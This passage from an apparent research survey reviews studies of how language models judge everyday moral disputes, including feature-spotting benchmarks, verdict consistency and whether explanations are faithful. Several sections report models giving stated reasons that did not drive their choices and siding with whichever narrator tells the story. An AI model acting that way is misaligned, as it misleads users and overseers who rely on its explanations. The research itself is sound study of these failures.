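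### What models cite in everyday conflicts

In *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) gave seven models 10,826 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude Haiku, PaLM 2 Bison, Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, all now old. Each model blamed the poster, the other party, both or neither, or asked for more information, and then explained its choice in a paragraph.

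The researchers sorted the explanations by six themes from an earlier study of the forum. They trained a classifier for each theme on more than 300,000 labelled posts and applied it to the models' explanations. In general, each theme appeared about as often in the explanations as in the posts.

| Theme | How often models cited it | Verdicts when a model cited it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm and offence | Most often of the six | Every model except Llama 2 cleared the poster less often |
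| Fairness and proportionality | More often than Reddit users did | Most models cleared the poster more often, GPT-4 by 15% |
| Feelings | Least often, and less than the posts raised it | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude cleared the poster less often, Claude by nearly 30% |
| Relational obligation | Less than the posts raised it | Little difference for most models |
| Social norms | About as often as the posts raised it | Models blamed the poster 5% to 10% more often |
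| Honesty | About as often as the posts raised it | Little difference for most models |

Neither intention nor respect is one of the themes. An explanation that excused someone for not meaning any harm would probably count under harm or feelings, if it counted at all. Insults fall under harm and offence with every other way of hurting someone, so the figures don't show how often a model objected specifically to insults. The theme closest to perception is feelings, which the models cited less than Reddit users did.

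The last column also can't show that a theme led to a verdict. The models produced the verdict and the explanation in the same answer, and a model that is going to clear somebody will naturally write about what they did or didn't owe the other person. Fairness would then appear alongside "not at fault" even if it hadn't influenced the decision.

Models that discuss the same considerations can still reach different verdicts, as their responses to one Reddit post show. The poster's 18-year-old sister, who has social anxiety, was too embarrassed to ask a shop assistant for emergency contraception, and the poster refused to ask for her. Most of the models discussed both her need for support and the benefit of facing her fears. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 blamed the poster, Claude Haiku and PaLM 2 cleared the poster, GPT-4 and Mistral blamed nobody, and Gemma blamed both. The top-rated Reddit comment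 relied on what the sister was trying to buy and what could happen if she didn't get it, which the models mostly left out.

In *Crocodile Tears* (April 2025), Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu tested the more basic question of whether a model notices that a moral value is at stake. They ran GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.2 90b and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 15 times each. The models made business and personal choices of three types: between a "sacred" value, such as workers' safety, and an ordinary one, such as profit; between two sacred values; and between two ordinary values. After each choice, the model rated how difficult it had been.

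All four models chose the sacred value over the ordinary one every time. They rated the difficulty of that choice at 2.30 on average, compared with 4.69 for a choice between two sacred values and 4.93 for a choice between two ordinary ones. People find the choice between two sacred values the hardest of the three, and GPT-4o followed the human pattern in 13 of its 15 runs, while Claude did so in only one. These results are reasonable evidence that the models reacted to the presence of a moral value. But Hubbard and colleagues didn't collect the models' reasons, none of the choices involved an insult, and a model could learn from text alone that people call certain dilemmas hard.

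### Whether models pick out the features that matter

A model can't explain a moral judgement well if it misses the morally relevant features of the case. Researchers disagree about how well models identify these features, an ability called moral sensitivity.

The writer of a typical vignette has already picked out some of the morally relevant details. "A senior surgeon publicly belittles a junior nurse" identifies rank, audience and contempt as the features that matter. A transcript of the whole meeting would also include talk about the rota, a broken projector and lunch, and it would record the words "let the adults talk" without labelling them as belittling.

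Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, compared these two situations. Their first experiment used 12 tidy vignettes from earlier studies. The second used 12 new ones that included irrelevant details and avoided morally loaded language. Six models listed the relevant features of each case and divided 100 points among them. They also explained why each feature mattered, gave an overall judgement and named any further information that would help. Members of the public did the same five tasks, as did professional philosophers in the second experiment. Almost 600 raters per experiment then compared pairs of answers and picked the better one for each task.

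From these choices the researchers calculated a score for each model, with the public's answers fixed at 0. The scores translate into winning chances:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(A's score − B's score))

The table shows the scores for identifying relevant features.

| Model | Tidy cases | Noisy cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.33 | No clear difference |
| o1 | +0.24 | No clear difference |
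| DeepSeek V3 | +0.17 | −0.14 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +0.14 | −0.35 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | −0.21 |
| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Three models did worse than the public on noisy cases. The differences from the public were modest. A score of +0.33 means that raters preferred GPT-4o's answer about 58% of the time, and −0.35 means that they preferred Claude's about 41% of the time. On noisy cases, no model differed clearly from the public at explaining why a feature mattered or at reaching a conclusion, so the weakness was mostly in noticing and weighting features.

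The human answers were also better than average, because several people answered each case and the researchers kept the best response, while each model was judged on its first. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that raters may have reacted to style, since models and people write differently. The philosophers did no better than the public, which suggests either that picking out features takes no special training or that the raters couldn't recognise expertise. The raters also judged whether the division of 100 points looked sensible, but nobody checked whether a model's verdict would change if a feature with 50 points were removed.

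For *MoReBench* (2025), 53 people with a background in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for judging responses to 1,000 dilemmas, at least 20 for each. A criterion might require an answer to mention a particular person whom the decision affects. The researchers gave half of the dilemmas to 14 models that reason before answering, and another model, GPT-oss-120b, checked their reasoning against the criteria. On average, the models met 52.7% of the criteria about identifying relevant considerations. Gemini 2.5 Pro met only 32.1%, and Qwen3-235B met 69.1%. But the models met an average of 81.1% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice.

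Almost half of the considerations were therefore missing, but no one mentions 20 points when answering a dilemma. The project's own philosophers tried to write very good answers of about 500 words, and these averaged 0.53 and 0.55 on a score where 1 is perfect. For models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, the graders usually saw a summary of the reasoning, which could have left out some considerations. Demeaning acts are probably rare in the dilemmas because the researchers removed scenarios that contained discrimination or bias.

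Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the comparison was unfair because the philosophers wrote checklists while the models wrote essays. They had models write checklists for 100 of the dilemmas and measured how much of the philosophers' checklist each model-written checklist captured.

| Model | Score of the model's essay | Captured by the model's checklist |
|---|---|---|
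| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 86.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4% | 81.2% |

This is good evidence that a model may be able to think of a point even if its essay omits it. It is weaker evidence of moral sensitivity. Llama 3.2 3B is tiny by current standards, yet its checklist did almost as well as those of models that cost vastly more to train. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models have the relevant moral knowledge. Another explanation is that a long list of general considerations will cover most of any other list, especially when irrelevant entries aren't penalised. Scoring each checklist against a different dilemma would show how much of the 80-odd per cent comes from generic points.

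They also found that the models' checklists contained many considerations that the philosophers had left out. Across 11 models and 100 dilemmas, 5,748 entries appeared only in the models' checklists and 2,542 only in the philosophers'. Two categories of these extra entries bear directly on demeaning acts: respect for dignity, which came up 50 times for the models and 4 times for the philosophers, and humiliation or shame, which came up 47 times and 4 times. So models raise these reasons without prompting, although each accounts for less than 1% of their extra entries. The largest group by far, with 2,559 entries, was advice on framing the problem and drawing practical conclusions, which a philosopher might not count as a moral consideration.

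Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 rewrite the human criteria it flagged as too specific, about 44% of them, and had Gemini 3.1 Pro check the results. The average essay score rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Some of the original criteria were needlessly hard to meet because they combined several demands. But broader criteria are easier to meet by design, and even a small model, Gemma 3 4B, met 4,013 of the 4,581 rewritten criteria for good answers, which makes them too easy to show which models reason well.

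Several of the same researchers then tried to measure sensitivity without a human standard. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues, 2026) introduced MORPH-1K, a set of 1,000 vignettes written by GPT-5.4. Eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20, listed the relevant features of each case. They repeated this after the researchers added an unrelated emotional story, irrelevant details or an old chat on another subject. A model that picks out the right features should give much the same list each time.

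To compare the lists, the researchers used a separate model that turns text into a series of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. They scored how similar each feature was to its closest match on the other list, with 1 meaning identical, and averaged the scores. The averages for the eight models ranged from 0.80 to 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists from unrelated cases, so the content stayed fairly stable. The number of features changed in most conditions, perhaps because models divided the same content differently.

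Kilov and colleagues point out that stability is necessary for moral sensitivity but doesn't guarantee it, since a model could produce the same vague list every time. Their comparison with unrelated cases partly guards against this, because a completely generic model would score just as high on those. A bigger worry is that an average can hide the loss of one crucial feature. Suppose a model lists five features of the surgeon's remark, and after someone adds noise, four still have matches at 0.9. The fifth, that the surgeon meant to belittle the nurse, is gone, and its nearest match scores 0.6. The average is (4 × 0.9 + 0.6) / 5 = 0.84, well within the range that counted as stable.

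The two noisy tests don't really contradict each other. MORPH-1K tested newer models and added distractions to the clearest examples of each moral concern. The noisy cases in *Discerning What Matters* also lacked the loaded words that signal what a case is about. A model might ignore an irrelevant story about a holiday and still overlook an insult that the text doesn't label as one.

### Changing the case to test a stated reason

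A model can give a complete and sensible list of features even if those features didn't affect its verdict. Researchers can test whether they did with a vignette experiment. If a model condemns the surgeon "because the remark was meant to belittle", it should judge the surgeon less harshly when the remark is meant as banter and everything else stays the same.

Deleting a feature is different from reversing it, because the model has to fill the gap. If the story no longer mentions the surgeon's aim, the model may infer malice. People in Korman and colleagues' experiment similarly assumed prejudice behind a remark that nothing else explained. A researcher who deleted the aim and saw no change might wrongly conclude that aims don't affect the model's verdicts. An edit can also add information by accident. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) notes that when a verdict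 shifts because a narrator adds self-criticism, the shift might be a reasonable response to new evidence.

A verdict can also have more than one sufficient reason. The imaginary model in the original vignette experiment rated the remark 9 when the surgeon meant to belittle a nurse who heard it, and it labelled anything rated 6 or higher wrong. Changing the aim to banter lowers the rating to 6, as does swapping the speakers while keeping the hostile aim, so the label stays the same in both cases. Making both changes lowers the rating to 3 and changes the label. Someone who changed one feature at a time and looked only at labels would conclude that neither mattered, although both did.

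Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned the basic idea into a general measure. A faithful explanation, in their sense, should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They collected answers and explanations from 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of similar questions. Other models then tried to predict the answer to the second question in each pair, once knowing only the first answer and once with the explanation as well. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

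score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the score is 0.10 / 0.30, or about 33%. An explanation that doesn't improve predictions scores 0.

All 18 models scored between 11% and 37% overall, but of the seven sets of questions, the moral dilemmas had the lowest average, at 6.0%. A score of 6.0% would raise a starting accuracy of 70% to just 71.8%. The dilemmas concerned a self-driving car that must either carry on or swerve, killing different people depending on the choice. In one, carrying on would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to carry on, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow "the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, again killing the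 men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

In that example, the victims' sex evidently mattered and the stated principle didn't determine the choice. A model could similarly say that the surgeon's remark is wrong because nobody should talk down to a colleague, and then excuse the nurse for saying the same thing.

The study gives only slight support for the idea that models hide reasons they have learned not to admit to, such as a preference for saving women. Badly misleading explanations were only about 1.1 times as common when two moral dilemmas differed in the social value of the people involved as when they didn't. In a task about predicting income, changing a person's education affected how often explanations misled, but changing their race or sex did not. Randomness is also part of why explanations fail to predict models' answers, because a model that might answer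 either way can't have a perfectly predictive explanation. It accounted for less than half of the shortfall in the two models that Mayne and colleagues checked.

They also replaced each model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. This lowered the score from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and from 30.2% to 28.0% for Claude 4.5. The small advantage of a model's own explanation suggests that the explanation contains some information about how the model decides. But most of the benefit came from having any sensible explanation of why someone might give that answer.

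Another approach is to work out a model's priorities from many choices and then check them against what it names. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, did this with choices between pairs of drugs, public policies or software tools. Four attributes, such as safety and durability, described each option as low, medium or high. GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B made each choice and named the attribute that had mattered most. The researchers fitted a formula to each model's choices:

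log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + b₃d₃ + b₄d₄

Here p is the probability of choosing the first option, each d is the difference between the options on one attribute, and each b is how strongly that attribute influences the model's choice. The attribute that most supported a choice is the one with the largest b × d in favour of that choice.

The formula predicted 80% of new choices, so the models were choosing systematically. But the attribute a model named matched the one the formula identified in only 61% of cases. Agreement ranged from 85% for GPT-5-mini on policies, when it reasoned first, to 37% for GPT-5-nano on software without reasoning. When the researchers replaced one attribute with a silly one, the symmetry of a drug's packaging, the models almost never named it. The models therefore gave plausible reasons, but often not the main reason for their choice.

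The formula may account for some of the mismatch, because it got a fifth of the choices wrong and because two attributes can matter almost equally. The method would still work fairly well for demeaning remarks. With a few hundred cases that varied in aim, audience, hurt and rank, a researcher could estimate which factors affect a model's verdicts and check whether the same factors appear in its explanations.

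No published study appears to have tested whether the reasons models give for judging an insult drive their verdicts. *On the Concept of Violence* (Stellato, Lancia and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, but it varied only the audience and did not collect reasons. Sixteen small open models labelled various acts as violence, non-violence or dependent on context. Half labelled it violence to insult someone in private messages on social media, and the same proportion did so for public comments. Among more than 3,000 followers of an Italian radio station, the figure was about 91% for both. This gives some reason to doubt an explanation from one of these models that stresses the public setting. But individual models could have changed their answers without changing the totals, and they were judging whether an insult is violence, not how wrong it is.

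### Changing the reasoning instead of the case

When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, researchers can test whether the reasoning affects the verdict by editing it and leaving the case unchanged. For example, if a model condemns a surgeon for a joke exchanged with a nurse, they might insert a line into its reasoning saying that the two exchange this joke every day, then let the model continue from there. If it condemns the surgeon exactly as before, the written reasoning probably had little influence. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses the term "post-hoc reasoning" for cases where the model's answer is fixed before it writes the reasoning.

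A model that sticks to its answer may also have good grounds, for instance if the inserted line contradicts the story. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of test, therefore requires that the inserted reasoning change the later reasoning or the answer, and that the whole output form a coherent argument. A model that keeps its original verdict can meet both requirements if it points out the false line and explains why it rejects it, but not if it drops the line without comment.

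Whether a model's stated reasons drive its verdict is a separate question from whether a feature of the case affects that verdict. For example, a surgeon's rank could raise a model's rating through internal processing, while the paragraph the model writes about rank before giving the rating has no further effect.

A looser test checks whether different kinds of stated reasoning go with different choices. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) classified models' explanations of six dilemmas using psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral reasoning, which run from fear of punishment at stage 1 to universal principles at stage 6. Almost all the explanations fell in stages 5 and 6, while the choices depended mainly on the dilemma. Nearly every model chose to break a rule in the cases about a trolley, stolen food and a promise, and nearly all kept the rule in a case about a doctor. This fits the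 "moral ventriloquism" hypothesis, that models have learned to sound like mature moral reasoners without reasoning that way, but genuine reasoning could produce the same result, because stages that barely vary can't explain much about the choices.

Experiments on a model's internal workings avoid relying on its explanations. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) examines 14 small and medium-sized open models using 73 pairs of sentences that differ in one morally relevant detail. The researchers focused on attention heads, components that pass information from one part of a text to another. They copied the output of certain heads from one sentence of a pair into the other. In every model, copying the output of some heads shifted the moral answer. Those heads are therefore a cause of the verdict, but more work is needed to determine what they respond to.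 The study was partly designed to test whether the same mechanisms also handle etiquette, a category in which it includes rude remarks. An insult like the surgeon's could count as either a moral matter or a matter of etiquette.

A user who sees one verdict and one explanation has none of these tools, and the most important kind of error, omission, is also hard to spot. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people who checked models' explanations of moral verdicts for mistakes noticed omissions less reliably than contradictions or invented facts. Their trust depended more on whether they agreed with the verdict than on whether they had found a mistake. Someone who already thinks the surgeon was wrong may not notice that an explanation leaves out the factor that decided the verdict. The user can do a rough check by swapping the two roles and asking again several times, each in a new conversation.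 If the explanation appealed only to the speaker's aim but the verdict changes when the nurse has the same aim, rank influenced the verdict.

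## Whether verdicts stay the same across cases and wordings

If a user swaps the surgeon and the nurse in a case and asks a chatbot again, the verdict may change because the speaker's rank or the new wording affected the model's judgement, or because its answers vary by chance. Researchers need separate tests to distinguish these causes, because a model can pass one test and fail another.

### Three kinds of consistency

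Repeatability means that a model gives the same verdict when asked the identical question in a new conversation. Robustness means that the verdict stays the same when changes to the text don't alter anything morally important. Like treatment means that the model gives the same verdict on two different cases if they share their morally relevant features.

Under the principle philosophers call universalisability, someone who judges one act wrong must also judge wrong any act that resembles it in every relevant respect. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, point out that rival moral theories all presuppose some consistency of this sort. Researchers can therefore test for it without choosing between the theories, but they still need to decide which features are relevant.

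If a model condemns the surgeon for saying "let the adults talk" on a Tuesday but not on a Thursday, it has made a mistake on any moral theory, though the pair of cases doesn't show which verdict is wrong. In a second pair, the surgeon and the nurse have either traded this line on every shift for ten years or met that morning. Their history affects what the surgeon probably meant and what the words convey on that ward. A model that is more lenient towards the old colleagues may be judging well, and it is more worrying if the verdict doesn't change at all. Most of the changes in verdict that experimenters have found when they vary rank or closeness are of this second type, so they are not faults in themselves.

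Models can also be too uniform, at least in how they justify their choices. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* found that models' explanations stayed at almost the same stage of moral reasoning whatever the dilemma, whereas people reason at different stages depending on the problem.

### The same question asked twice

Current models give fairly consistent answers when asked the same simple moral question again. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that a Claude Haiku model repeated its answer to identical prompts 97.5% of the time over four weeks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 98.8% over two weeks, and a third model, Luna, 85.6% over three to fourteen days. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, asked five models about 100 scenarios three times each, with and without reasoning. The yes-or-no verdict varied across repeats on 0 to 7 of the 100 scenarios,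 depending on the model and the setting.

These figures matter for every other test, since a verdict that changes after an edit might have changed without it. If a model calls the surgeon's remark wrong in 90% of runs, two runs with identical wording will disagree 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. An experimenter who changed Tuesday to Thursday between the runs could easily mistake this random variation for an effect of the edit.

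### Retelling the same dispute

The largest study of robustness in everyday disputes is *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, which Tom van Nuenen and Pratik Sachdeva published in March 2026. They collected 2,939 posts from early 2025 on the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Some of the disputes probably involve insults, but the study doesn't report results for these separately. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B judged the disputes by blaming the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or asked for more information.

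Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewrote each post in eleven ways. Three were surface edits that removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one, such as the weather. Two changed the point of view. One kept the first person but dropped the forum's slang, and the other called the narrator "the main person". The other six added a persuasive line, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" or a claim that the other party had done this before.

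The table shows how often each kind of rewrite changed the verdict. The last column shows how often three runs on the unedited post did not all agree, which the researchers use as a noise floor.

| Model | Surface edits | Point of view | Persuasive line | Noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 13.4% |
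| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 9.8% |
| All four | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% | 8.3% |

Surface edits probably had a small effect of their own, although Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the flips they produced are largely within the noise. GPT-4.1 and Claude flipped at rates above their own noise floors, and those floors overstate how many flips chance would produce. The noise floor counts a dispute if any of three runs differs, whereas the flip rate compares one new verdict with the majority of three earlier ones. If a model gives its usual verdict 90% of the time, three runs will fail to agree 27% of the time, but a fourth run will differ from their majority only about 12% of the time.

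No such correction could explain the point-of-view result. In 37.9% of the disputes, verdicts stayed the same under surface edits but flipped when the point of view changed. Across all eleven rewrites, 58% of the flips reversed whether the narrator was to blame at all. Verdicts were least stable in close cases. Those that blamed both parties or neither flipped far more often than those that blamed only the other party, and a model whose verdict had varied between runs on the original post was roughly twice as likely to flip on a rewrite.

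Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewrites and agreed that every one kept the core conflict. But one reviewer noticed unintended changes in 19 and the other in 8, and judging by the figures, only one rewrite was on both lists. Such small changes are evidently hard to spot, even for people looking for them.

### Does it matter who tells the story?

Calling it a fault when a verdict flips with the point of view assumes that the narrator is morally irrelevant. The narrator doesn't change the facts of a quarrel, but a model has only somebody's account of them, and it is reasonable to trust some accounts more than others.

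Suppose the surgeon writes, "I meant it as banter." Surgeons who were bantering might say this 90% of the time, and surgeons who meant to belittle the nurse might say it 60% of the time, to protect themselves. A reader who started at even odds should now think banter is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60% likely. If a neutral narrator says the same thing, most readers will treat it as certain. The two versions describe the same event but give the reader different evidence about the surgeon's intention. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva concede that even their careful rewrites can change how much agency or intent a reader sees.

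The persuasive lines suggest that models treat what narrators say about themselves as evidence. The share of verdicts blaming only the narrator rose by 4.3 percentage points when the narrator reported that other people disapproved, and by 1.9 points when the narrator insisted they had done nothing wrong. In one post, a man had tried to talk his anxious girlfriend out of drinking caffeinated tea. When his closing question about whether he was in the wrong became "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him. People might well react the same way, but the study didn't test any.

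However, credibility is a poor explanation for most of the point-of-view flips. The original posts were already in the first person, so the first-person rewrite kept the same narrator, yet it still flipped 21.3% of verdicts. The third-person version flipped 27.3%, only six points more. Each version also had its own question and labels. The forum version used the forum's abbreviations, while the third-person version offered choices such as "Main_At_Fault". The 24.3% average therefore combines the effects of narrator, style, question and labels, and the narrator may account for a fairly small part.

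The direction of the flips is also weak evidence against the credibility explanation. If models had been discounting self-serving claims, a neutral retelling should have cleared narrators more often. Instead, 1,852 of the point-of-view flips went from clearing the narrator to blaming them, and 1,254 went the other way. The evidence is weak because most of the original verdicts cleared the narrator and so could flip only towards blame.

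A sharper test is to present the same dispute once from each side. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports that a model sided with the narrator in both versions in 45.3% of cases. Distrust of interested witnesses can't explain this, since it would count against both narrators. If the model treated the surgeon's case this way, it would tell the surgeon that the joke was fine and the nurse that she was right to object. The researchers then trained the model to give stable verdicts when they reordered the material. It still sided with both narrators in 44.0% of cases, and it accepted the user's framing of the problem slightly more often (7.5%, up from 5.2%).

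### Labels, order and the form of the question

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also left the story alone and changed how they asked for the verdict. When the models had to explain themselves before choosing a label instead of after, 22.8% of their verdicts on unedited posts changed. Moving the same instructions into the system message, where developers put standing instructions, changed 22.5%. When the models received only the post, without any instructions, 55% changed. On a larger sample of 1,200 edited and unedited texts, the formats with fixed labels agreed on 67.6% of verdicts. A common way to correct such a figure for lucky matches is Cohen's kappa:

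kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The reported kappa of 0.55 implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 28% of the verdicts, and that agreement between formats was a little over halfway from chance to perfect. Only 35.7% of verdicts stayed the same across all three alternative formats, including the one without instructions. Four models designed to reason at length, including DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, still changed their verdicts 19.4% of the time.

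Two features of the design inflate these numbers. The researchers chose the sample to contain equal numbers of each verdict, so it held a larger share of the fragile shared-blame cases than the full set did, which makes the comparison with the 7.5% and 24.3% less informative. When the models gave free-form advice, GPT-4.1-mini had to convert the advice into a label, and some of the 55% must be errors in that conversion. In a check on 59 responses, it agreed with one human rater 47.5% of the time and with the other 55.9%, while the two raters agreed with each other 67.8% of the time.

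The result that matters most in practice probably still holds despite this. The models blamed only the narrator in 38.2% of verdicts when they used fixed labels, but in only 9.2% when they gave free-form advice, where they offered support and practical suggestions instead. A surgeon who describes the meeting to a chatbot without asking for a ruling is much less likely to be told that the remark was wrong.

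Renaming an option can also change a model's choice. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) re-examined an earlier study of which people a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. They altered the original prompt, which called the two outcomes "Case 1" and "Case 2", without changing its meaning. The models they tested are all old now.

| Model | Changed when labels became (A) and (B) | Changed when the outcomes swapped places | Same answer in all 16 prompts |
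|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53.2% | 51.7% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 38.3% | 78.2% | 0.01% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36.4% | 43.1% | 1.28% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 19.8% | 19.3% | 12.61% |

Mistral's 78.2% arose because the model mostly picked the same label, largely regardless of the outcome under it, so swapping the outcomes reversed its choice. One version of another model, OLMo, chose "Case 2" 99% of the time. In the earlier study, about three-quarters of the relevant first options spared old people over young ones, so a model that always picked the first option would have seemed to value the old more. The same could happen with insults if an experimenter always listed the surgeon's remark before the nurse's.

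The last column makes the models look less consistent than they are, because sixteen prompts give an answer many chances to change. A model choosing between two answers at random would give the same one to all sixteen only about 0.003% of the time. Oh and Demberg also sampled answers at a temperature of 0.6, so some would have changed even if the same prompt had been repeated exactly. They found high accuracy when one outcome killed people and the other spared them, which suggests that the models could follow the instructions and that the difficulty was in weighing one life against another.

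Newer models rarely change their verdicts when a scenario is simply reworded. Madur gave GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B ten pairs of paraphrased scenarios. Each model gave matching verdicts on at least nine pairs, whether or not it reasoned first. Ten pairs are too few to estimate a precise rate, but a flip rate like Mistral's would have been obvious.

### Irrelevant events and added feelings

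A longer irrelevant passage can shift verdicts more. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, adapted 30 short passages from a psychological database of personal stories and placed them before moral cases. The passages described events such as a pleasant picnic, getting ready for work or a foul smell. The researchers also tried 30 images. They read the probability of each answer directly from the model, so random sampling couldn't have caused the shifts.

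In cases with an obviously decent option, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant passages lowered the probability that Llama-3.2-3B would choose it by about 30 percentage points on average. Most of this drop probably came from adding any passage at all, because unpleasant passages lowered the probability by at most 9 points compared with neutral ones in any model. But tone clearly mattered when Gemma-3-4B judged other people's conduct. Unpleasant passages raised its probability of answering "It's wrong" by 48 points compared with no passage and by 53 points compared with a neutral one. On 250 disputes from the Reddit forum, the passages shifted verdicts, but in no consistent direction.

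GPT-4.1, the only large model in the main comparison, shifted its verdicts less than the small models did. Telling models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably reduce these shifts, and it made Gemma and Llama more sensitive to such context. One of Qwen3-4B's reasoning traces suggests why irrelevant context might matter. It includes speculation about whether an earlier bad experience would put the person in a bad mood, as if the question were what that person would do and not what they should do. A passage about a foul smell is relevant only to what the person would do.

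People aren't perfectly consistent either. Shaw and colleagues cite experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made shoppers more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made passers-by less helpful, though critics dispute how much such experiments show. The researchers didn't test people on their own cases, so their study can't show whether people are more or less easily distracted than GPT-4.1.

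Saim and Jiang's study of added emotions, which included people, found that emotions reversed up to 20% of binary judgements. The study used sets of four similar claims, two reasonable and two not. It is reasonable to expect a boyfriend to take you to dinner because it's your anniversary, but not because you cheated on him. Saim and Jiang added the same feeling to all four claims and counted a reversal when the unreasonable pair got higher ratings than the reasonable pair. This is mainly a weakness of small models. Negative emotions caused reversals in 20% of the sets for Llama-3.1-8B and 19% for Qwen-3-8B, but in only 3% for GPT-5.1 and 4% for Gemini 3 Flash.

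For comparison, four people rated 100 everyday situations from the study's other dataset. On the seven-point scale, their ratings averaged 3.82 without an emotion, 4.02 with a positive one and 4.07 with a negative one, so they did not show the small models' pattern of approving after joy and disapproving after anger. But this is weak evidence that people are steadier than models in general. GPT-5.1's average shifts were about as small, at +0.12 and −0.24. One rater's average rose by 0.85 points after negative emotions, and another's fell by 0.26. Each person also rated all three versions of a situation and may have noticed that only the feeling had changed, whereas the models rated each version separately. The study did not give people the sets of four claims, so the 20% cannot be compared with a human figure.

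The added feelings may also have been relevant to the judgements. Some templates began with "Out of" followed by the emotion, which presents an emotion such as anger as the motive for the act. Remorse raised the models' ratings despite being unpleasant, and relief tended to lower them. A thoughtful person might respond the same way, because remorse shows that someone takes the wrong seriously, and relief can suggest that they expected to get caught.

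### Like cases and consistent rankings

Tests of whether models treat similar cases alike usually change who the people in the case are. Madur wrote ten scenarios in three versions each, varying features such as nationality, race, age and occupation. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave at least one verdict that differed from the others in the same set in three of the ten sets, GPT-5.5 in two, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash in one each. With reasoning, each of the four models did so in one set. The features also included criminal history, which can be relevant to some judgements. The measure doesn't show which group a model treated more harshly.

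Nokhiz and colleagues looked for contradictions within a single moral outlook. They asked Mistral-7B, GPT-OSS-20B and Llama-3.1-8B to respond to three variants of the same situation from one outlook, such as utilitarianism. Gemini and human annotators then translated the answers into logical statements about what is obligatory or permitted, and the researchers compared the answers in pairs. Up to 78% of these pairs contained a contradiction, depending on the outlook and the scenario. However, the variants raised slightly different moral tensions, and a utilitarian may properly answer differently when the consequences look different, so the figure probably includes some justified differences.

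Judgements that look sensible one at a time can also be inconsistent with each other. Suppose a model rates humiliating a nurse as worse than betraying a colleague's secret, betraying the secret as worse than mocking a patient's religious medal, and mocking the medal as worse than humiliating the nurse. These three judgements about care, loyalty and sanctity form a circle. No set of wrongness scores could produce them, because humiliating the nurse would have to score higher than itself. Judgements that avoid such circles are transitive, meaning that whenever A is worse than B and B is worse than C, A is also worse than C.

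In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, published in November 2026, Katelyn Wasson and colleagues tested five models for transitivity with reasoning switched off. They used short descriptions of acts that each violate one of seven values: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. For each of the 21 possible pairs of values, the model chose the worse act. The researchers repeated this at six levels of severity and in both orders of presentation, which gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all.

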